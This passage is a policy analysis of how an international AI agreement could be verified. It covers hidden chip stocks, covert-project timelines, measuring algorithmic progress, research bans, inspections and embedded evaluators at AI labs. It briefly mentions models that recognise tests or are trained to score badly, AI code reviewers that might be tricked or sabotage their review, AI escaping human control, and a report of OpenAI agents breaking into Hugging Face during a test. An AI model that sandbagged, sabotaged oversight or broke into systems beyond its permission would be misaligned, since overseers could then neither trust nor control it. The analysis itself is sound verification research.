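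To overtake the visible developers, the covert project needs better methods than theirs. Suppose its efficiency rises 10× a year, while an agreement holds the visible developers to 3×. The covert project would catch up in 4.4 years if the visible developers' compute stayed constant, or in 10.4 years if their compute doubled every year. It is hard to see how a project with so few chips could improve that much faster, unless the agreement forbade the visible developers from using some very effective methods.

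Which comparison matters depends on what the parties fear. If some level of capability is dangerous in itself, for example because an AI at that level could escape human control, a covert project that reaches it is a disaster even if monitored systems are more capable. If the parties mainly fear that a rival will gain a military advantage, the gap between covert and monitored systems matters more, and progress in monitored systems offers some protection.

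If an agreement halts frontier AI development, a covert project can take the lead by catching up and continuing. One of Plan A's authors argued that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage under that plan, in which monitored AI keeps improving, but might give it a significant one if everyone else had stopped.

### Why the authors expect it to take more than a decade

Astral Codex Ten reports AI Futures Project's calculation that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. One reader took the scenario's covert branch to mean that the project would have AI as good as the top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The reader was puzzled that this would take more than ten years when, in the scenario, developers racing without an agreement would have reached superintelligence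 about a year after the point at which the agreement stopped them.

AI Futures Project argues that compute drives progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. Its *Plan A*, a list of open questions published the day after the scenario, estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would go about six times more slowly, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8 times. In the growth model from Eth and Davidson's argument, this corresponds to a λ of 0.78, meaning that extra research effort gives somewhat less than proportional progress.

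If the rule held for a 200-fold reduction, the explosion would be about 62 times slower (range 18 to 120), so a year's work would take about six decades. With 1.5 million hidden chips it would take about 26 years, and with 3 million about 15. The authors' own figure for 500,000 chips is much shorter. They expect some better methods to leak to the project, which would speed it up. The rule may also not hold for a reduction this large, because they estimated it for a single tenfold cut.

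The table of software gains shows that the paper's forecast, in which 500,000 hidden chips take ten years to match the original visible research compute, requires their efficiency to rise by no more than about 1.7× a year. That is well below every estimate of recent algorithmic progress in language models. It is not unreasonable for a small project cut off from other researchers, but it would be too low if the project could copy most of what others discover.

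Hidden chips also wear out. One commenter on the scenario believed that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and asked how a covert project would replace them. If that is right, a thirteen-year project would outlast two full sets of chips. Replacements would have to come from factories under joint audit, so each purchase would risk discovery. The commenter gave no source for the five-year figure, and a project that expected to finish in two or three years would not need replacements.

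### What could make it faster

Plan A would require companies to publish their AI research. The reader who questioned the ten-year figure objected that a covert project would then see almost every new method. The authors accept that ideas, unlike chips, leak, so they want most visible progress to come from larger training runs and want researchers to favour methods that help only at very large scale.

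At full speed, 500,000 H100s would take nearly eight months to perform 10^28 FLOP. The visible runs planned for 2035 would be ten thousand times that size. Methods that help only in runs larger than 10^28 FLOP would be of little use to the covert project, but better data, better reasoning training and other improvements that work in smaller runs could still leak to it.

Another commenter asked what would stop a covert project from developing the methods that everyone else had agreed to ban, and nobody in the discussion of the open questions answered. Such methods are the most likely way for a small project to overtake the visible developers, because those developers would not be using them.

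Stealing a finished model would save far more time than copying a method. Plan A's monitored developers reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. In the reader's account, the covert project gets there around eight years later and then takes only about a year to reach superintelligence, although by then it has had a decade to improve its methods. A thief who obtained an expert-level model in 2035 might therefore avoid most of the delay that Plan A relies on.

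To prevent theft, the plan would keep the models in data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. Guards would also search people for storage devices. AI Futures Project says it does not know whether the parties could establish early on that theft was preventable. The scenario assumes the parties become confident enough to resume scaling in January 2030, but AI Futures Project says they could remain paused if they were not.

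A covert project could distill a stronger model without access to its weights, by collecting its answers as an ordinary customer and training on them. The list of open questions includes how to better limit the capability that a student model can gain this way. Distillation would mostly help the project catch up with stronger models, not overtake them.

AI could also supply the researchers that a secret project would struggle to recruit. The project would want to hire few people, since any of them may talk, but it could run very large numbers of AI researchers. In Eth and Davidson's estimate, hundreds of thousands of copies needed only tens of thousands of chips, and the covert project would have 500,000. One commenter started from an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. On that basis, 1.5 million hidden chips could support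 1.5 million human-level minds if the project found software as efficient as the brain.

Adding automated researchers would not give the covert project more chips for experiments, and the chips running them could not train test models at the same time. Whether they could remove much of the project's disadvantage therefore depends on how far labour can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of this conflict, so the question remains open.

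AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Its ten-year figure is most plausible for a project that starts with late-2020s methods and receives only occasional leaks. It is much less plausible if the project can steal or distil a model that already does good AI research.

### How much risk of a missed violation is acceptable

No search will prove that there are no hidden chips, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections, which would also have given each side opportunities to spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States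 asked for seven.

Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government thought it should accept, and that neither came from seismology. The negotiators also disagreed about procedures and treaty language and never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

Technical evidence still limited what each side could reasonably claim. A state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would work well and thought any possibility of cheating was enough reason to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the trick was and what would happen to a state that got caught. A similar argument could arise over whether 0.25 or 1.5 per cent of the world's chips are missing.

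Faster software progress leaves less time to find a covert project. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 20 per cent chance of finding one in any given year. Their chance of finding it is 89 per cent over ten years, 66 per cent over the 4.8 years the project needs to make its 200-fold gain at 3× a year, and 40 per cent over the 2.3 years it needs at 10×. To be 90 per cent sure of finding it in time, they would need a 21 per cent chance each year if they had ten years, and a 63 per cent chance each year if they had 2.3.

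These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true detection rate. The commenter who raised the failure of old chips put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70 per cent. One of the plan's authors thought detection of a project this size very likely, but was less sure of that than of the technology projected in the scenario for 2040.

Wasil and colleagues say that verification should give reliable warning before a state gains a meaningful advantage. Daley adds that a regime that discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A government might therefore reasonably accept a search that misses 1.5 per cent of chips if it expects a covert project to take fifteen years, but reject it if it expects the project to take two.

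To make such disputes easier to settle, Daley suggests that governments agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for. Independent teams would repeat the tests, and a panel trusted by both sides would publish the conclusions with their margins of error. Seismologists did something similar for the nuclear test ban through an international group of experts, but that took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, with results revised as the technology changes.

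## Can algorithmic progress be measured well enough to limit it?

Chip counts don't measure how well a developer uses its chips. An agreement could instead have inspectors test what new models can do or examine how developers trained them. The four main ways to do this work only on models and sites that a state has declared.

| Check | What inspectors receive | What they work out | Sign of a violation |
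|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for unexplained gains | Access to each new model and a record of its training compute | How far its scores exceed what that compute would have bought at signing | A gain too large for the margin of error |
| Efficiency audit | Training code and data, to run on a trusted cluster | The FLOP needed to reach a fixed score, compared with the figure at signing | The FLOP needed has fallen faster than the agreement allows |
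| Code review | The code of every large training run | Whether each method was known at signing | A useful method that nobody had declared |
| Shared ceiling | Access to each new model before anyone uses it | Its score against the current limit | A score above the limit |

### Gains that declared compute cannot explain

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that states are obeying limits on AI research. One is to have outside testers check whether models are still improving under an agreement that freezes both compute and research, since they should have stopped. If inspectors know from their meters that compute has not grown, a better model points to forbidden research or better data.

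Inspectors could quantify the gain from algorithmic progress with the formula that Ho and colleagues used for test scores. They would fit the formula to the models that existed when the agreement was signed, then convert how far a later model scores above the fitted line into an equivalent increase in compute.

Suppose that ten times more compute adds ten points to a model's score. A model five points above the line would then represent about a threefold gain in efficiency. But the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points on the Capabilities Index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. On the same assumption, the ends of that interval are nearly a factor of five apart in compute, so the uncertainty could hide a threefold gain.

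Inspectors would at least have compute records, which outside analysts usually lack. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried to explain a sudden jump in the scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. One explanation was that Anthropic had used unusually large amounts of compute, which fitted leaks about a new, larger class of model. Another was that Anthropic had tuned the model for the benchmarks used to score it. The essay could not determine the cause because it found no reliable compute figures.

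METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to a trial of such measurement with proper access. Anthropic gave METR about eleven weeks of access to internal data, including results from unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research but called that share very uncertain.

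Reviewers found a gain, ruled out compute and identified a likely cause, which is the inference a treaty would need. But even with the company's cooperation, their overall estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If an agreement had treated a 1.5-fold speed-up as a violation, METR could not have said whether one had occurred. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

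A test also detects a gain only after a developer has made it. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024, but its analysis includes models released as late as November 2025. Even METR's eleven weeks could be too long. Efficiency rises by about a third in that time if it doubles every six months, and nearly sixfold if automated research shortens the doubling time to a month.

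According to Scher, current tests are also unreliable for models that recognise when they are being tested. A developer with something to hide might also train its model to do badly on them. Scher adds that researchers cannot yet predict well what a given amount of compute and data will enable a model to do, and concludes that a surprising score can only give inspectors a reason to investigate further.

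### The compute needed to reach a fixed score

An efficiency audit would estimate A, algorithmic efficiency, directly. The method has a long history as research. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* counted the compute needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and tracked how that number fell as methods improved. It made similar comparisons for other tasks, and their yearly rates differ enormously:

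| Target | Reduction in compute | Equivalent yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image-recognition network | 2× in 17 months | 1.6× |
| English-to-French translation | 61× in 3 years | 3.9× |
| The board game Go | 8× in 1 year | 8× |
| The video game Dota 2 | 5× in 3 months | 625× |

The Dota 2 figure comes from a single repeat of an earlier project, and that pace is unlikely to last a year. But negotiators would have to choose a target, and their choice could determine whether a developer appeared to comply.

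In an audit, inspectors could take the code and data from a declared training run to a trusted cluster and train a model until it reached a score chosen at signing, on test questions the developer had never seen. They would then divide the FLOP needed at signing by the FLOP needed now to find the efficiency gain. A thousand H100s at full speed would take about three hours for a run of 10^22 FLOP and twelve days for one of 10^24 FLOP, so the amount of compute would be manageable.

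No published agreement design seems to include such an audit, and it is not among Scher's 28 mechanisms. The closest is IFP's proposal that AI companies publish how much of their progress comes from each source, such as better algorithms, better data or distillation, measured in effective compute. But IFP recommends against requiring this by law, so the figures would be voluntary and self-reported, not audited.

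The main difficulty is that inspectors can measure only the methods a developer hands over. A laboratory that had secretly cut its training costs tenfold could submit last year's code. Inspectors could make this harder by taking the code from a run that produced a working product, since the developer would then have to use the worse method for that product. The audit would still give only a minimum for A. A short audit would also miss methods that help only in large runs, as the transformer's growing advantage with scale illustrates. Inspectors would have to repeat the run at full size to catch those.

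OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, suggests a simpler measure. Developers would compare their models' perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each next piece of a text that its developer kept out of training. Its logarithm is the prediction error in the scaling laws. For OpenAI's models, the logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki argues that the measure will stay useful as ordinary tests become too easy. Inspectors could combine it with declared compute to estimate pre-training efficiency.

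Measuring perplexity would have missed much of the recent progress, however. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period came from reasoning models and other training after pre-training. Epoch AI found that capability was speeding up in those years. Perplexity scores also depend on the test text and on how each developer divides text into pieces, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

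One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, still thought perplexity was a much better guide than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to explain a very large part of the recent acceleration. That is a good reason to collect perplexity figures, but a treaty limit would need a measure that also covers later training.

### Reviewing the code of training runs

Inspectors who review code do not have to measure how much a method helps. Scher proposes that operators of monitored clusters submit the code for all their training runs, or for those above a certain size. An automated reviewer would check that every method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. It could report only whether the run complied, which would keep the code confidential.

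The check is meant to catch a secret discovery when it becomes most useful. Eight H100s were enough to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But a cluster that small cannot train a large model quickly, so its owner would want to use a big declared data centre, where the reviewer would see the new method.

How much code review adds depends on the size of legal runs. MIRI's draft treaty allows nothing above 10^24 FLOP, which a hundred hidden H100s could complete in about four months. Their owner could train faster at a declared site but would not need one. Under AI Futures Project's Plan A, the largest runs would reach 10^32 FLOP, far more than a small hidden cluster could complete. Code review is therefore more useful in an agreement that lets monitored runs grow than in one that stops them. Under either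 agreement, it would miss a project with 500,000 hidden chips, which could discover a method and train with it in secret.

Reviewers would also need a list of the methods that existed when the agreement was signed. Leading companies keep their best methods secret, so each would have to give inspectors a confidential record of them. Otherwise a company could present a new discovery as an old trade secret. Companies might resist, since a leak of these records would give rivals the results of years of research.

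Some improvements would not look like new methods. The Chinchilla rule, for example, might appear in code as a change to two numbers, and better training data leaves even less trace. Scher suggests limiting how much of the training data AI may write, or which models may write it, but the techniques for proving what data a model was trained on are not ready to use.

The reviewer would be an AI system that both governments would have to trust. They would need to know that it had examined every run, that nobody had tricked it with misleading code, and that it had not sabotaged the review. IFP describes a possible design in which a trusted AI inspects a rival's secrets, answers a narrow question such as whether a breach occurred, and then has its memory wiped. IFP considers this technology immature, along with the others for checking how rivals use their chips, and says that by some optimistic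 counts barely 50 people work in the field.

### A ceiling that the parties raise together

Plan A allows for methods improving and limits how capable the resulting models can be. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would train advanced AI only at audited sites, under a ceiling on capability that both raised at the same time and rate. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when models reached the level of the most capable people, and spend about ten years making AI safe.

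With a capability ceiling, inspectors would not need to know A. A developer that reached the ceiling with a tenth of the usual compute would not break any rule, because its system would be no more capable than its rival's. The parties could therefore tolerate a lot of algorithmic progress, though the plan still includes measures to slow it, to limit what a covert project could do.

But inspectors would need to show that a model was below the ceiling, and Scher says nobody can currently put an upper bound on what an AI system can do. A model that fails a test might still pass it with better instructions, more tools or further training.

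Statistical uncertainty adds to the problem. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show the limit of its ability. If a treaty had set the ceiling at 66 hours, inspectors could not have ruled out that this model had already reached it. At the 131-day doubling time METR measured for 2023 to 2025, going from 12 to 66 hours takes more than ten months. Honest developers would have to stop that many months of progress short of the ceiling to be sure of staying under it, unless testers wrote enough harder tasks to narrow the range.

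The ceiling would also have to apply to models that companies use only internally. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Inspectors who tested models at release would learn months late that a model had broken the ceiling. Testing during training would give earlier warning and let a developer stop before the run was complete.

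A narrower limit might be easier to defend. Scher considers a rule meant to keep models from automating the work that produces better algorithms. Coding material could make up no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Testers would try further training to bring out hidden skills, but they still could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

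IFP suggests a less drastic response to crossing a threshold. If a company's automated research became too risky, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work or serving customers. A false alarm would then do less harm than under a treaty that counted the breach as cheating, so the parties could act on weaker evidence.

### What the companies' own indices add

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the research AI leads, which comes earlier in the process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index alongside figures on how the company oversees its AI agents and divides its compute. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.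 Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the 26 per cent figure for August 2026 refers to AL4, that AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work, and that no measured area had reached AL5.

An agreement could use the index as an early warning, because AI that leads research could speed up algorithmic progress later. But the index does not measure how much progress results. METR put the pace of improvement in October at 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate, a far smaller change than the index's rise since February. A cap on the index would also be easy to evade, because a company could lower its score by having people write longer instructions or approve more steps. The company could also edit the internal messages and documents on which the ratings are based.

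Anthropic acknowledges some of these problems, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Other internal measures are weaker still. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

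Outside reviewers have found problems that readers of the published figures could not have seen. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models of the time posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the staff survey behind the argument was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. In its November assessment, METR compared public and private versions of a later risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

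A treaty would need this kind of access at every major developer, with one method for all of them and records of both compute and unreleased models. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, but a rival government would also want to check their evidence. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

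The same conflict would be sharper between states. Evidence about why a model improved may consist of the methods that a treaty is meant to keep from spreading. Giving both governments the evidence would speed up whichever was behind, while withholding it would leave each relying on inspectors it might not trust. Full access would not settle every dispute either. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it.

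### Grounds for an inspection

These measures are good enough for deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose that 5 of 100 declared developers are secretly improving their algorithms, and that a test flags 80 per cent of the cheating developers and 10 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag about 14 developers, four of them cheating. A flag would be too weak to justify an accusation, but enough to justify inspecting those 14 instead of all 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the error rates of such a test.

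The same measures could help an agreement keep its compute thresholds up to date. Audits of declared developers would give the technical body in MIRI's draft better evidence than outside estimates, and the body could act on a rough figure. If the audits suggested that efficiency had risen three- to sixfold, the body could divide the threshold by six and accept that some harmless runs would need approval.

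A treaty could not enforce a limit on the rate of algorithmic progress, such as a rule that efficiency may rise by no more than 3× a year. Published estimates of the recent rate range from about 3× to about 60× a year, so the parties could not agree on how fast progress had been before the rule, let alone whether a rival had exceeded the limit.

A clean result would not prove compliance. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. In the example of 100 developers, passing the test would lower the chance that a particular company was cheating from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, but it would give no evidence about whether a covert project existed.

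## Can researchers and their work be monitored?

Audits and tests reveal a better method only after someone has used it in a declared model. An agreement could instead forbid the research that produces such methods and require monitoring to check that nobody does it. Scher and colleagues included such a ban in the draft treaty they wrote for MIRI because they think limits on chips would fail without it.

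### What the draft treaty forbids

The draft covers research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on ways to train across scattered sites or otherwise escape the compute thresholds. It also covers the design and manufacture of better AI chips, since a hidden data centre with more efficient chips would draw less power and be harder to find. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general ability.

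A research division within the treaty's technical body would classify each activity in these areas as either controlled or banned. States would monitor controlled research and open it to the division's reviewers. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Under this wording, if a company in one country hired a programmer in a second to run chips in a third, all three states would be responsible. In his 2026 paper on verifying such a ban, Scher uses "restricted research" to mean only banned research.

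Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They favor doing it anyway, partly because the compute needed for training falls every year and because progress sometimes jumps, as it did with the transformer. They also worry that a different approach to AI might succeed with so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect it. Today's systems need much more data to learn than a person does, which suggests to them that far more efficient methods remain to be found.

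Governments have restricted research before. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. But the Constitution protects speech, and the courts have never settled how far such rules can go. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), a talk on an early version of the draft, describes a later case about publishing encryption methods that also ended without a ruling binding on other courts.

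The draft lets each state set penalties, which could include prison. Scher guesses that the threat of punishment, together with social stigma and lost investment, would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative.

AI Futures Project estimated that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold. If the same rule holds for research effort in general, cutting that effort to 10 per cent would lengthen the time that efficiency takes to rise a hundredfold. At a starting pace of 3× a year, that time would grow from 4.2 years to about 25, and at 16× a year, from 1.7 years to 10. A cut to 1 per cent would lengthen these times to about 150 and 60 years. However, a government that ran a covert project would shield its researchers from the law, so the ban would deter them least.

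### Whom inspectors would watch

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret national project with good security and its own hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break this rule while obeying most others. Academics and small groups might continue the research out of conviction, though he expects them to make slow progress unless they find an entirely new approach. Inspectors can visit a company, but they would have to discover a secret national project before they could inspect it.

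Scher puts the number of people whose work would matter in the tens of thousands. The estimate depends on who is included. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the announcements and technical reports of six leading models and got 2,708. They raised this to about 5,000 to account for companies, such as Anthropic, that publish no such lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

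Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now do closely related work. The researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track where these people work. Since a ban would put many of them out of a job, Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which began in 1994 and kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

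A list of known experts is most useful for watching companies. A new approach to AI could come from a few people with ordinary computers who have never worked at a leading laboratory and so would not be on the list.

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, many of which do not depend on knowing the researchers' names. He divides them into four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

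| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on staff computers, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, checks on what users ask models to do, lists of approved models |
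| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Limits on AI that can do AI research, protection of such models from theft, secrecy about methods |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is for national leaders to declare publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders.

### Finding covert projects

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find a covert project. A treaty would give staff a secure and, if necessary, anonymous way to report one, and a reward for doing so. He models the reward on an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

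The draft's whistleblower provisions focus on protection. They would require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would void any contract that forbade a disclosure. Scher and colleagues are less sure about rewards, because a government might see rewards as paying its citizens to betray it. They hope that some people inside a secret project would fear superintelligence enough to speak up anyway.

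How well this works depends heavily on how many people are involved. Suppose each member of a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. A project of 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure within a year, and a project of 20 would have an 18 per cent chance. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the true chances could be much lower.

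Intelligence agencies would start with known experts and organisations, using intercepted communications, informants, and financial records of chip rentals or hiring. They could look for unsuspected projects using the methods that have exposed secret weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncover undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. The draft also includes a rule from Cold War arms control, under which states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring.

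AI research is harder to spot than a weapons programme because its only bulky parts are chips and data centres, and it can be done with few chips. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took no more than eight H100s, which the draft lets anyone keep without declaring them. Much of the forbidden research could therefore run on legal equipment, and finding that equipment would not prove a violation.

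A state that suspected a violation could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the other side had not declared. The host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search anyone who left. Those measures might stop someone from removing a large stock of chips, but the 24 hours would also give a small team time to erase its records.

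A more serious weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the inspected state no right of refusal, but no state has ever used the Convention's procedure.

### Watching declared laboratories

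For companies that accept inspection, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would screen all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only apparent violations. This would go further than reviewing the code of large training runs, because it could catch an idea before anyone used it at scale. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security holes. As with the review of training runs, foreign inspectors would need proof that the system had screened everything.

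Researchers could evade the check by keeping an idea off the company's computers. To counter this, Scher suggests monitoring software on work devices and, in the strictest version, secure rooms that researchers enter without their phones. He also suggests full-time auditors, as in the American nuclear industry, where the government has stationed inspectors at every power plant since 1978.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, propose a much more intrusive version of this called whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.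 AI systems would help them search the material.

Choussat and Khoja think governments could monitor researchers and their work now, because it needs no new technology. They say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of every experiment, so a company would only have to give inspectors permission to read these records. The inspectors could check the jobs that used the most compute for forbidden research, limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, and restrict the subjects on which a company further trained its models. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use to find hidden projects.

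Those checks would find large hidden sites but not a cluster of eight chips. Missing such a small cluster matters more for MIRI, whose draft is meant to stop frontier research altogether, than for Choussat and Khoja, who want to slow AI development and above all to prevent an intelligence explosion.

The main drawback is that each government would learn the other's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can get these secrets anyway by hacking, recruiting insiders, or waiting for employees to change jobs. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases to count warheads for more than two decades.

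Neither reply is fully convincing. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but reading a laboratory's code teaches the method. A thief gets secrets a few at a time and may not know which ones matter, while an inspector would see everything and could ask the staff to explain it.

An inspecting government could also use what it learned in a covert project of its own. A reader of AI Futures Project's scenario raised this objection to a similar idea, in which Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. If one laboratory discovered a way to build superintelligence cheaply, both governments would know, and either could use it in secret. The reader thought fear might stop them both, but said this would take much more fear than signing the treaty had.

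### What outside evaluators see today

The closest thing to whole-lab inspection so far is voluntary and carried out by private organisations. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills the previous month. Apollo says that no test of a finished model could have caught this, and recommends evaluators who work inside AI developers with the same access as employees.

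In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

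Anthropic moved first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute these in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less access and independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

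No evaluator has fuller access at Anthropic than METR, but METR's staff are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The first two exclusions would make little difference to a treaty, but architecture is some of the most important information for limiting algorithmic progress. An inspector enforcing a research ban would have to be able to recognise a new architecture, as the transformer once was.

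The number of auditors is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who draw on decades of experience.

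OpenAI has not gone as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November, but argues they do not provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible because those commitments were much weaker than Altman's promise.

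According to Reuters, both companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about exposing trade secrets. The companies choose their own evaluators, too. A rival government would be very unlikely to accept either condition. But these arrangements give outsiders experience working inside a laboratory, which any treaty would need.

### Where forbidden research begins

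Even inspectors with full access might not be able to tell which research is forbidden. The draft forbids methods that would "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" cut compute, but often nobody knows how much a method will help until someone tries it at scale. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance but acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict.

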